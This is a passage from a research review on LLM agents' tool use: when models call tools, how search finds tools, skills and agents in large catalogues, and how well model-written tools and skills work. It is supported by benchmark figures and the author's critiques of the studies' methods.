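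The six models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, called tools too often. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models cut necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. On average, they made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy. On hard tasks, they made 0.35 fewer calls but lost 11.1 points. Asking the models to reason about the need for a tool before acting sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

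The researchers then recorded which tasks each model failed without tools, and trained a simple classifier to predict those failures from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing the request. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

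Using the classifier to start each answer with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" cut tool calls by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The title's claim that agents "already know" slightly overstates the finding, since a separate classifier had to extract the information. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

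Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested judgement and behaviour separately in 18 larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their 1,076 tasks include some that need outside tools, some that the model can do alone, and some that combine the two. In one setting, the model only lists the tools it needs. In the other, it does the task and can call whatever it likes. The score for each task compares the model's set of tools X with the correct set T:

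J(X, T) = (tools in both sets) / (tools in either set)

If a task needs a scan reader and a currency converter, and the model chooses the scan reader and a calculator, it scores 1/3. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for choosing none and 0 otherwise.

All 18 models scored at least 96% at listing the tools for tasks that needed outside help, but their scores for using those tools ranged from 56% to 97%. Models did worse on tasks that needed no tools. GPT-5 correctly judged that 94% of these tasks needed none, but still called a tool on 41% of them. GPT-5.5 judged 68% correctly and called a tool on 67%.

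A model can make unnecessary tool calls and still answer correctly. Qwen3-Max called tools on 81% of the tasks that needed none, but still passed 96% of them. An agent that behaves like this wastes tokens on searches and might also create tools it doesn't need. Adding irrelevant tools reduced the share of tasks on which models both judged and acted correctly, which is another reason to keep the tool list short. The benchmark may have favoured GPT-5, which helped create it, and newer models could do better.

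### Whether models can tell that a tool is missing

A model may correctly recognise that it needs a tool but fail to notice that none of its tools is suitable. In *RealControlBench* (2026), the agent should call a suitable tool if it has one, ask a question if the user left out a required input, and abstain if no available tool can do the job. For example, if the agent has a scan reader but the user forgot to name the folder, it should ask for the folder. If it has no scan reader, it should abstain, and could then search for one or create one.

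Models often carry on with a task even when they have no suitable tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes agents that invent a tool that doesn't exist or misuse an irrelevant one, even in simple situations, and reports that training for stronger reasoning makes the problem worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ToolBeHonest, on which leading models scored only 37 to 45 out of 100 at recognising tasks that their tools could not solve. ToolBeHonest gave the models the tools in advance and asked whether they could solve the task, while *AgentAbstain* is closer to real work because the agent has to discover the problem while using its tools.

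Large catalogues have gaps too. In PayPal's test, four of 49 queries (8%) had no matching tool: one asked to extract text from a web page, two involved screenshots, and one needed access to a Confluence wiki. Saha and colleagues chose varied and difficult queries, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often PayPal's employees run into a gap. They also left these four queries out of their accuracy figures, so the test measured how well the search ranked existing tools, but not whether an agent would notice that the right one was missing.

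The four gaps also call for different responses. An agent with a shell and internet access could probably write a tool that takes screenshots or extracts text from a public web page. To read the company wiki, it would also need permission, which it can't get by writing code.

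## Does search find tools and agents that do the job?

The tests of LIBRA and PayPal's search checked only whether each system returned the right entry. Other researchers have started the tools, run the agents and graded the results.

### How many listed tools start

The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers in August 2026, up from 16,548 less than six weeks earlier. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) picked 400 of them at random and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 (48.8%) responded properly, 150 (37.5%) never started, 53 (13.3%) needed login details, and two were no longer available to download. Of 24 well-known servers that Afsar chose by hand, 16 started.

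A single attempt counts a temporary fault as a failure, so the true share of working servers is probably somewhat higher. The sample covers only servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a JavaScript package service. These make up just under a third of the registry. The sample leaves out servers hosted online, and in an audit that Afsar cites, 41.6% of the servers found on the open internet disappeared within three days.

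A server that won't start does limited harm, because the agent detects the failure at once and can try the next result. In the cost model above, this adds to s, the cost of searching. A scan reader that starts, accepts the invoices and returns the wrong totals causes the much larger loss L.

### Good descriptions and good performance

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agents whose descriptions best match a request are also the ones that can do the work. Its 9,759 agents come from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the site agent.ai. A model wrote 2,952 concrete queries from the agents' documentation, such as a request for a mind map of a particular article in *Nature*. It also wrote 259 high-level descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources", each linked to about ten concrete queries.

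For each query, the researchers used a hybrid search to choose twenty agents and then ran them, for a total of 66,740 runs. A model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an agent that scored at least 4 counted as suitable. The researchers then tested how highly thirteen search methods ranked the suitable agents.

Their main measure is NDCG, which gives more credit for a suitable agent near the top of the results:

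DCG@k = rel₁ / log₂ 2 + rel₂ / log₂ 3 + … + relₖ / log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

Here relᵢ is 1 if the agent in position i is suitable and 0 if it isn't, though it can be between 0 and 1 for requests with several parts. The first five positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. Suppose the catalogue contains at least five suitable agents, but only the second and fourth of the first five results are suitable. The search scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, so its NDCG@5 is 1.06 / 2.95 = 0.36, usually written as 36.

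The paper reports that the best method on concrete queries, ToolRet, scored 37.5 at rank five, and the best on high-level descriptions, BGE-Large, scored 23.1. These are probably scores for the first result alone, because the paper's NDCG at rank five is identical to its precision for all thirteen methods and both kinds of request. That would be very unlikely with five results but is normal with one. The recall figures also fit this reading. If the columns are mislabelled in this way, ToolRet's first result was suitable a little over a third of the time on concrete queries, and the best scores at rank five were 31.7 on concrete queries and 20.1 on high-level descriptions.

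Search did poorly on high-level requests. No method's top twenty agents together covered all the linked queries for more than 3.4% of the descriptions. A user who asks for "help with my bookkeeping" is therefore much less likely to get a suitable agent than one who asks for the monthly totals from forty scanned invoices.

The marking behind these scores seems sound, since the model's marks matched those of human markers on about 97% of 500 runs. But the researchers ran only twenty agents per query, and a capable agent outside those twenty presumably counted as unsuitable. ToolRet, BGE-Large and the keyword method BM25 had chosen the twenty, and all three finished in the top four on concrete queries, so the test may favour them. The queries also came from the agents' own documentation, which should make matching easier than with real users' queries. On questions from two existing benchmarks,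 Humanity's Last Exam and a set of finance tasks, the best scores for the first result were only 27.1 and 24.2, though there may have been no capable agent for some of those questions.

Letting the search also use examples of each agent at work did not reliably improve its results. BGE-Large's score for the first result rose from 31.8 to about 37, but ToolRet's fell from 37.5 to about 31.

### Trying candidates before choosing

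If descriptions are a poor guide, another option is to test the candidates. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues had models write short test queries for 100 of the high-level descriptions, ran the candidate agents on those queries, and gave the answers to four rerankers. Three rerankers improved by 0.2 to 1.0 points of NDCG@5, and the fourth, which used GPT-5.2, lost 1.7 points. They write in the abstract that trial runs can "substantially improve ranking quality", but changes this small could be due to chance.

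In *GRETEL*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported larger gains for individual tools. For each tool that an ordinary search returns, a model tries to build a valid call from the user's request. Their system runs the calls in a sandbox, and a model reranks the tools based on the results. In one example, a user wants a flight from San Francisco to New York. The tool with the best-matching description needed an airline code that the user had not given, so GRETEL moved it down and ranked a tool that returned flights first.

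Most candidates failed their trials. Of the top five from the ordinary search, 42% failed because the model could not build a valid call, 25% ran but returned nothing relevant, and 18% hit a server or login error. That left 15% that worked. With GRETEL's reranking, the pass rate for the first ten results, a strict measure of whether they could serve the request, rose from 69.0% to 82.6%. (The same table lists a higher recall for five results than for ten, which is impossible, so its figures need some caution.)

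The trials themselves contributed little of this gain. On a subset of 10,000 queries, the pass rate for the first five results was:

- 52.5% with the ordinary search
- 58.1% when a model reranked the results without any trials
- 58.5% when the model also saw the results of real calls
- 62.9% when, after a call failed, another model invented a plausible response

Nearly all the advantage over a plain reranker therefore came from treating broken tools as if they had worked. This helps a search find the tool the benchmark lists as correct, but that tool may not run when a user needs it.

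*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* tested BRIA, its system for investigating candidates in separate branches, on three models from late 2026. GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each had a catalogue of 1,897 tools and 75 tasks from each of two benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real MCP servers, GPT-6 Luna scored 62.4 with BRIA (1.9 points above the best rival method), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8 (14.4 points above) and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 81.5 (2.9 points above). Branching helped most when a request could refer to any of several databases and only one held the answer. An agent that tried the databases one at a time might stop at the first plausible record.

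BRIA did much worse on PlanBench-XL, where each task needs a chain of at least five tools. In one task, the agent is given a shipment number and must find out when a refund was completed. It has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the refund and finally the refund's completion time. The later tools have little in common with the wording of the request. With BRIA, the models completed 22.7%, 37.3% and 38.7% of these tasks, compared with 76%, 100% and 100% when they received the right tools at the start. The best competing method, MCP-Zero, matched BRIA on Gemini 3.8 Flash but used more than twice as many input tokens.

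The cause was mostly missing tools. On all 327 PlanBench-XL tasks with GPT-6 Luna, BRIA's searches found a complete chain of tools for only 83. When they did, the agent answered correctly 82% of the time. In another test, GPT-6 Luna received all the right tools mixed with three times as many faulty or misleading ones. It completed 48% of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 88% with BRIA's branches. Trying candidates is therefore a good way to choose between tools that a search has found, but it doesn't help if the search missed the right one. BRIA also limited its trials to tools that only read data, because an agent that tried out three payment services, for example, could pay the same bill three times.

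### Missing tools and long lists

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how missing tools affect task success. Four models attempted the same 150 tasks under different conditions. When given about eight tools, including the ones they needed, the models passed between 37% and 54% of the tasks. When a search had to pick eight tools from a catalogue of 1,168, pass rates fell by 16 to 23 percentage points, and the model with the highest score lost the most. The search returned all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks. Across all the search conditions, the models made 1,905 attempts without a tool they needed, and only one passed.

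For one of the models, MiniMax M3, the researchers separated the effect of missing tools from the effect of a long list. Its pass rate fell by 20 points with the eight tools that the search returned, but by only 8 points with the whole catalogue of 1,168 tools, nearly all of them irrelevant. With 32 search results, it did about as well as with the whole catalogue. For this model, a search that returns too few tools is worse than no search, at least if the entire catalogue fits into the context window.

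The schemas for a large set of tools often don't fit in a model's context window. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a Qwen agent with 2,000 tools loaded could not attempt any of its ten tasks for this reason. When the same agent called the tools through code, it completed nine of the ten.

Older models did worse with long lists. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models 500 requests, each with one correct tool among a varying number of others. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.2% of the time from 10 tools and 88.2% from 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also lost about 10 points over that range. With 2,000 tools, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65%. An embedding search that cut the list to ten raised it to 76%, but a BM25 keyword search lowered it to 59%, because the right tool was missing from its shortlist 39% of the time. Other models wrote the requests,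 in cleaner language than people use.

A few similar entries hurt search more than many unrelated ones. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), when the other skills were unrelated, an embedding search ranked a correct skill first 97.7% of the time in a pool of five and 84.1% in a pool of 100. When the other skills resembled the correct one, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%. This is a problem for a registry that lists dozens of scan readers.

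Sorting tools into a hierarchy by function may help agents search them. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), all four models tested did better with such a hierarchy than with a flat list, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates.

### Finding, loading and adapting a skill

Skills add further ways to fail, because an agent has to read the instructions and apply them to its own case. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested agents on 84 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark. People had written curated skills for each task.

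Searching repeatedly worked much better than searching once. When the task description was the only query, the first five results contained 47.0% of the curated skills (Recall@5). When Claude Opus 4.6 used agentic search, they contained 65.5%.

The researchers then made the conditions harder step by step. The table shows the share of tasks passed, averaged over three runs:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
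|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills supplied, agent told to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills supplied, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

These conditions separate three failures. An agent may not find the right skill, may not load a skill it has available, or may load a general skill but be unable to adapt it to the task.

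Loading was the biggest problem for Claude. When loading was optional, it loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of its runs. When the researchers added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five, this fell to 31%, and the pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. Having to search the whole collection lowered the pass rate by only another 3.4 points. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of its runs, and forcing it to load them all made no real difference. Its pass rate dropped most, by almost 14 points, when the curated skills were no longer available. *Skill-Use* (2026) also tests separately whether an agent recognises a relevant skill from its description and whether it carries out the instructions.

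With the curated skills removed from the collection, Kimi and Qwen scored one or two points lower than with no skills at all, possibly because they spent effort following unhelpful instructions. Claude scored three points higher. With only 84 tasks, all of these differences could easily be chance. When the collection still included the curated skills, searching it helped all three models.

The top rows of the table also set an unusually high standard. One task is to find which days had flooding at a set of monitoring stations. Its curated skills include instructions for downloading the water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together are almost a solution. Few users will find a published skill that fits their job so closely. When the search could return only general skills, the missing details may not have been in any of them, so the third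 failure may be partly due to a gap in the catalogue.

### Rewriting skills for the task

When retrieved skills fit a task poorly, an agent can try to write better ones. In the same study, Liu and colleagues had the agent attempt the task with the retrieved skills, note which advice helped, write new skills for the task, and start again. In one case it combined a skill on splitting a neural network across several processors with one on custom gradient calculations, and the new skill contained a technique that neither original explained.

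Rewriting retrieved skills helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills. Claude passed 57.7% of the tasks without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones. Kimi passed 46.6% without skills, 50.6% with retrieved skills and 56.2% with rewritten ones. Qwen passed 44.7% without skills, gained nothing from retrieved skills and passed 49.1% with rewritten ones.

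Rewriting skills helped Claude only when the collection contained relevant ones. On SkillsBench, it raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but made no real difference when it didn't. With the curated skills included, rewriting lowered Kimi's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which skills had helped.

Practice gave the agent an extra attempt at the task, though it could not see the official tests. The study did not compare it with an agent that practised without skills and kept notes. Extra attempts explained nearly all of TroVE's apparent advantage on mathematics problems, and they may explain part of the advantage here. When the agent instead improved each skill in advance, without seeing the task, Claude's score on Terminal-Bench rose only from 61.4% to 63.3%.

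### Searching 965,000 skills with newer models

The most favourable results for search come from *Skill-Venus* (November 2026), by Dai, Qu and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Agents could search a collection of 965,000 skills whenever they needed one during a task. The team also trained the search on performance, using about 392,000 recorded runs. They picked out cases in which an agent had searched, loaded a skill, applied it and made visible progress, then trained a small embedding model to rank such skills highly for similar queries. The search can therefore use evidence from past runs without running every candidate again for each new user.

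The table compares the average score without skills, with this search, and with the right skills supplied. The last column shows the gain from search as a share of the gain from supplying the right skills. For the first row, this is (71.5 − 32.7) / (82.5 − 32.7) = 78%.

| Benchmark and model | No skills | Search | Right skills supplied | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBench-Venus-E, Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7 | 71.5 | 82.5 | 78% |
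| SkillBench-Venus-E, GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 | 81% |
| SkillBench-Venus-E, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.6 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 96% |
| SkillEval-v1, Qwen3.8-27B | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.5 | 37% |
| SkillEval-v1, GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.8 | 73.7 | 80.0 | 63% |
| SkillEval-v1, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 59% |

The first three rows show how well search can work under good conditions. Dai and colleagues built SkillBench-Venus-E themselves, using a model to write tasks from skills in the collection and keeping only tasks on which those skills had improved the results. On SkillEval-v1, which comes from another group, the search delivered 37% to 63% of the possible gain. The same calculation for the 34,198-skill study, using the rows in which the agent decided what to load, gives 30% for Claude, 68% for Kimi and 56% for Qwen. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but outside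 Ant's own benchmark, newer models and a trained search do not clearly deliver more of the possible gain.

Much of the benefit on that benchmark came without special training. BM25 keyword search scored 70.3 with Qwen3.8-27B, 1.2 points below the trained model and well above the 62.6 of the untrained embedding model. BM25 suits agents because they tend to search for their next step with a few exact keywords, but it did badly with HumanMCP's longer requests in ordinary language. The best search method therefore depends partly on whether a person or an agent writes the query.

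DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash searched about 38 times per task on SkillEval-v1, so the search cost s in the cost model above may be many times the cost of a single query.

In all these tests, the collection contained the right skill for every task, but results generally got worse as the researchers enlarged it from 50,000 skills to 965,000. SkillsMP, a public index of skills, grew from 1,727 entries to more than 4.1 million in about a year, so an agent searching it today faces over four times as many skills as the largest collection tested.

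## Do tools written by models work, and are they used again?

The cost model for choosing between search and creation used an illustrative value of 10% for g, the chance that an agent writes a faulty tool and doesn't notice. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how often created tools are correct, and both suggest that g can be much higher.

### Tools that start but fail strict tests

The first benchmark is Tool-Genesis, in which models write an MCP server from a requirement alone. Xia and colleagues built it from 86 real servers with 508 tools. They turned recorded calls to those servers into tests and had a model write more where coverage was low, for a total of 9,441 tests.

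The evaluation first starts each created server, then compares its schemas with the originals and runs its tools on the tests. The strict version of the tests includes boundary cases and invalid inputs. Finally, a fixed agent running Qwen3-14B tries to complete tasks with the created tools, and another model judges the results.

Each cell in the table shows the result of a single attempt, followed by the result when the model could spend up to ten steps running and repairing its code:

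| Model writing the tools | Servers that start | Tools that pass strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 94.1% | 16.1% → 24.6% | 37.2% → 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% → 97.7% | 3.7% → 25.5% | 10.3% → 58.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2% → 97.6% | 8.7% → 23.5% | 21.5% → 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.0% → 74.4% | 12.9% → 19.5% | 22.4% → 44.9% |

(These figures come from the paper's results table. Its running text gives different ones, such as 72.6% on the strict tests for Gemini 3 Flash.)

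Repair got most of the servers running, but wrong answers are harder to spot than crashes, and no model's tools passed the strict tests much more than a quarter of the time.

Task success is much higher than the strict test scores, partly because a typical task uses only about three tools and may never give them an awkward input. The paper also describes task success as relative to the same agent's success with the original tools. If so, GPT-5.1's 60.4% means about 60% of that level, and the share of tasks completed is lower than 60.4%.

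The requirement doesn't specify the exact output, so some tools may have failed the strict tests because they returned correct answers in a different layout from the original tool's. The newest models tested also date from late 2025, and current ones presumably write better code.

### How a wrong tool can pass its task

The second benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, tests the tools an agent writes and keeps. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 work through sessions of eleven tasks. The agent starts each session with a few supplied tools and can keep any it writes. Two of the tasks need something the supplied tools can't do, such as decoding an unusual binary file format. Later tasks need the same capability again, combine it with others, or supply malformed data.

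Researchers saved 222 tools made by three tool-creation methods and ran each on 10 to 22 held-out inputs for its intended capability. Of these, 215 (96.8%) got every input wrong. Hand-written tools for the same 16 capabilities passed all the tests.

Nothing had flagged the faulty tools during the sessions, because the benchmark checked only the answer to the current task. Suppose an agent needs the total from an invoice and writes a tool that returns the largest amount on the page. On an invoice that shows a net amount, the tax and a total, the largest amount is the total, so the agent passes the task. The next invoice also shows a larger balance owed from earlier months, and the tool returns that instead.

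A smaller test with a Claude Sonnet model had a similar result. The agent wrote a decoder for one of the binary formats, along with its own tests, and the decoder passed half of those tests. The whole session scored 95%, but the decoder failed on all twelve held-out inputs.

A model can also complete a task without help from the new tool. Haiku completed 34% of the tasks when it could not create tools, and between 29% and 36% with the three creation methods. Many of the successes therefore probably didn't depend on the created tools.

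96.8% is probably too pessimistic for created tools in general. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the file formats have exact rules that it could not have learned in training. There were only eight sessions, and repeating them three times gave similar outcomes, so the 222 tools probably include many near-copies.

Some tools may also have failed because the tests covered more than the tools were written to do. A function from the Sonnet test that computes CRC32, a standard checksum, scored zero for correctness. It may compute the checksum correctly and still fail, because the tests cover the larger job for which the agent wanted a checksum. The hand-written tools show that the tests can be passed, but they don't rule out this explanation.

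Tool-Genesis is probably the better guide because its tools are more ordinary. Its strict test scores don't translate directly into g, since many users will never trigger a boundary case. But if g were 50% and the other figures in the cost model stayed the same, creating a tool would take the equivalent of 210,000 tokens. Searching first would then be worthwhile if the chance of finding the right tool exceeded about 7%, compared with 29% when g was 10%.

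### Skills that models write for themselves

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills written by models on 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and software engineering. In the first session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. The table compares its pass rate with the rates for no skills and for curated skills:

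| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Compared with using no skills, models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with curated skills. These figures are from the current version of the paper; an earlier version reported a loss of only 1.3 points for self-written skills.

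Li and colleagues read some of the runs to find the causes. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skills and attempted the task in a single run, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the agent produced the required file.

Agents that did read the skills could pick up mistakes from them. One task was to work out the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill asserted that the scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units, so both agents that ran it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The researchers later changed the marking to accept either reading, so the task itself may have been unclear.)

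The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly was close to an answer key. The agent wrote it inside the task environment, and it listed the faulty parts of the web page and the order in which to fix them, so it would have been little use on another page.

These results are better evidence that self-written skills don't help than that they do harm. A skill that an agent never opens can't make its work worse, so something else must explain part of the loss. The pass rates also appear to count missing runs as failures, which could explain about 1 point of the loss for Opus and GPT-5.5, and up to 3 points for Gemini.

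In finance, skills that models wrote for themselves barely improved their scores. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks such as building a share portfolio and estimating its losses in a crisis. Curated packages of documents and tools raised the average score from 36.6 to 52.8, while self-written skills raised it by only 0.5 points. With self-written skills, the typical number of tokens per task also doubled, from about 20,000 to 40,000.

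They also tested the documents and tools in the curated packages separately. The documents alone added 5.6 points and the tools alone 19.5. On stress tests, which estimate losses under a given scenario, agents scored 1.7 with neither, 8.6 with the documents and 46.9 with the tools. The tools alone did better overall than the full package, because agents had only twelve turns per task and used some of them to read the documents.

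The self-written skills consisted only of documents, so comparing them with the curated documents is fairer. The self-written skills scored 37.1 and the curated documents 42.2. In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues removed a limit that had cut long documents short. Self-written documents then added 3.9 points, and human-written ones scored another 6.6 points higher. But the curated packages had an advantage because the researchers wrote them for this benchmark. For example, one of the documents lists the four labels that the marking accepts.

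### What optimisation adds

In both of these studies, the agents wrote skills without first testing them on similar tasks. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, added that step. Their system starts with a generic skill for each task and improves it in rounds:

1. An agent attempts training tasks with the current skill, and an optimising agent reads the record to find out what went wrong.
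2. The optimising agent writes one or two new versions of the skill. For each, it predicts what the change will fix and what result would prove the prediction wrong.
3. The system scores the new versions on validation tasks.
4. A separate agent reviews each version. It rejects any that changes nothing of substance, that can't be used as written, or that the working agent never loaded.
5. The optimising agent chooses which version to build on, or stops. It can create at most four new versions per skill.

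The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, and the system improves them in the same way before it starts on the others. After one revision, when a new version's score tied with the old one's, the optimising agent had to check that the new version had made progress on the failure it was meant to fix. The system chose 83% of the tied new versions with the original instructions and 54% with the improved ones.

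In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the starting skill, it failed all five test attempts. According to the record of a training run, each individual part was correct, but a file combining several parts was not. The optimising agent added an export script to the skill, along with rules for grouping the parts and placing them in the scene. With the new skill, the agent passed all five attempts.

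The researchers tested the system on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than any in the table above:

| Skills available to GPT-6 Luna | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written | 42.9% |
| Self-written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| Curated | 56.4% |
| Optimised with the original instructions | 55.9% |
| Optimised with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

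This model scored only 2.6 points lower with self-written skills than with no skills. Testing and revising the skills brought them level with the curated ones, and improving the instructions added another 4.8 points. Differences of four or five points are uncertain with so few tasks, but the optimised skills also beat the curated ones when Tao and colleagues switched the model to GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% vs 61.2%) and when they switched the harness to OpenCode (56.9% vs 53.3%).

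The optimised skills had an advantage over the curated ones. SkillsBench requires skills that cover a whole class of problems and rejects any that leak a task's answer. The optimising agent worked on one task at a time and could read the tests and reference solutions of the training tasks. In the 3D example, it took the grouping rule from the code that had generated the correct answers. If the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, part of the gain comes from information about how the benchmark marks answers.

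The benefit of optimisation also varied by field. In mathematics, the pass rate was 92% with optimisation and 40% with curated skills, though on only five tasks. Curated skills had higher pass rates in cybersecurity (68.6% versus 51.4%), natural science (67.1% versus 57.1%) and finance (37.8% versus 26.7%).

Optimising a skill took about 8.8 million tokens on average. If each use of the skill saved 12,000 tokens, as in the earlier break-even example, it would take more than 700 uses to save that many. Most of the tokens came from a cache and so cost less, and a higher pass rate may justify the expense anyway. Optimisation also needs tasks that a program can mark. For the invoices, that would mean a set of scans with known totals.

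### How often agents reuse their tools

In the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study, Mak and colleagues encouraged the agents that could save tools to reuse them. They counted how many tools the agents used in a later task, and how often calls to reused tools succeeded compared with new shell commands:

| Model and benchmark | Tools created | Used in a later task | Successful calls, reused tools | Successful calls, new commands |
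|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.8, TheAgentCompany | 21 | 12 (57%) | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Opus-4.8, APEX-Agents | 32 | 14 (44%) | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5, TheAgentCompany | 12 | 6 (50%) | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.5, APEX-Agents | 10 | 10 (100%) | 80.1% | 86.2% |

The agents created few tools, given that the benchmarks have 174 and 480 tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote only ten on APEX-Agents but reused all of them. Its reused tools failed more often than its new commands, perhaps because code written for one task didn't quite fit the next.

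On the APEX-Agents tasks where agents called a saved tool, they used an average of 63,000 more tokens than shell-only agents did on the same tasks, and scored about the same.

The 25% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in *CUAWright* counts files that the agent ran again within a single task, so it doesn't show how many would have been useful in later tasks.

LAGO's 84% reuse rate is a share of choices, not of stored agents, so a few popular agents can produce a high rate even if the rest of the library goes unused.

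In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's test, agents that reused a tool passed the task only about a third of the time. Agents that had only the supplied tools passed at the same rate, so the difficulty of the tasks explains at least some of the failures.

### Training one model to write and use tools

Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B equally on making tools and using them. When the model uses a stored tool, it sees only the schema, so a vague description leads to wrong answers and a lower reward. A model that never has to use its own tools doesn't get this feedback. They also tested each new tool on questions harder than the solved examples it was built from, which penalises tools that only fit those examples.

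On unfamiliar types of problem, the trained model scored about 80%. CRAFT came much closer to that score than TroVE did, reaching 76.5% with the same base model. The trained model's answers averaged 100 tokens, compared with 3,206 when the untrained model reasoned without tools.

Other models also did better with the trained Qwen3-4B's tools. LFM2.5, which has 350 million parameters, solved 11.6% of the unfamiliar problems without tools, 23.4% with tools written by the untrained Qwen3-4B, and 42.9% with tools written by the trained version. The much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 74.5% with the trained model's tools and 71.9% with its own. In ToolSmith's tests, a small model lost accuracy when it wrote its own tools, and these results suggest that training may be able to fix that weakness.

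Training one model to both write and use tools seems to help. When the researchers trained a separate model for each job, the pair scored 58.9%, compared with 78.3% for the jointly trained model. The two versions also differed in other ways, including which model tried out the tools during training, so joint training may not explain the whole gap. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training problems were puzzles with exact answers, which most office work doesn't have.

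### Designing software libraries for other agents

Agents also build on code that other agents wrote. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied software libraries, which are packages of code that programmers include in their own programs. Libraries are larger than a single tool, and programs use them directly, without a tool schema.

The benchmark has 15 design tasks, one of which is a library for reading the options that a user types after a command. The designing agent receives a list of required capabilities and two or three sample problems, and decides everything else itself. Three less capable models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash) then write programs with the finished library. Across the 15 tasks, there are 242 programs to write. Each is scored as

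score = q² × ρ

Here q is the share of tests that the program passes, and ρ compares its simplicity with that of an expert's program written with an established library for the same purpose. The value of ρ is 1 if the program is at least as short and simple as the expert's, and 0.5 if it is twice as large and complex. A program that passes every test but is twice as large and complex as the expert's scores 0.5, and one that passes 80% of the tests and is as short and simple as the expert's scores 0.64.

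The table shows averages multiplied by 100, except for the costs:

| Library used | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Established human-written library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

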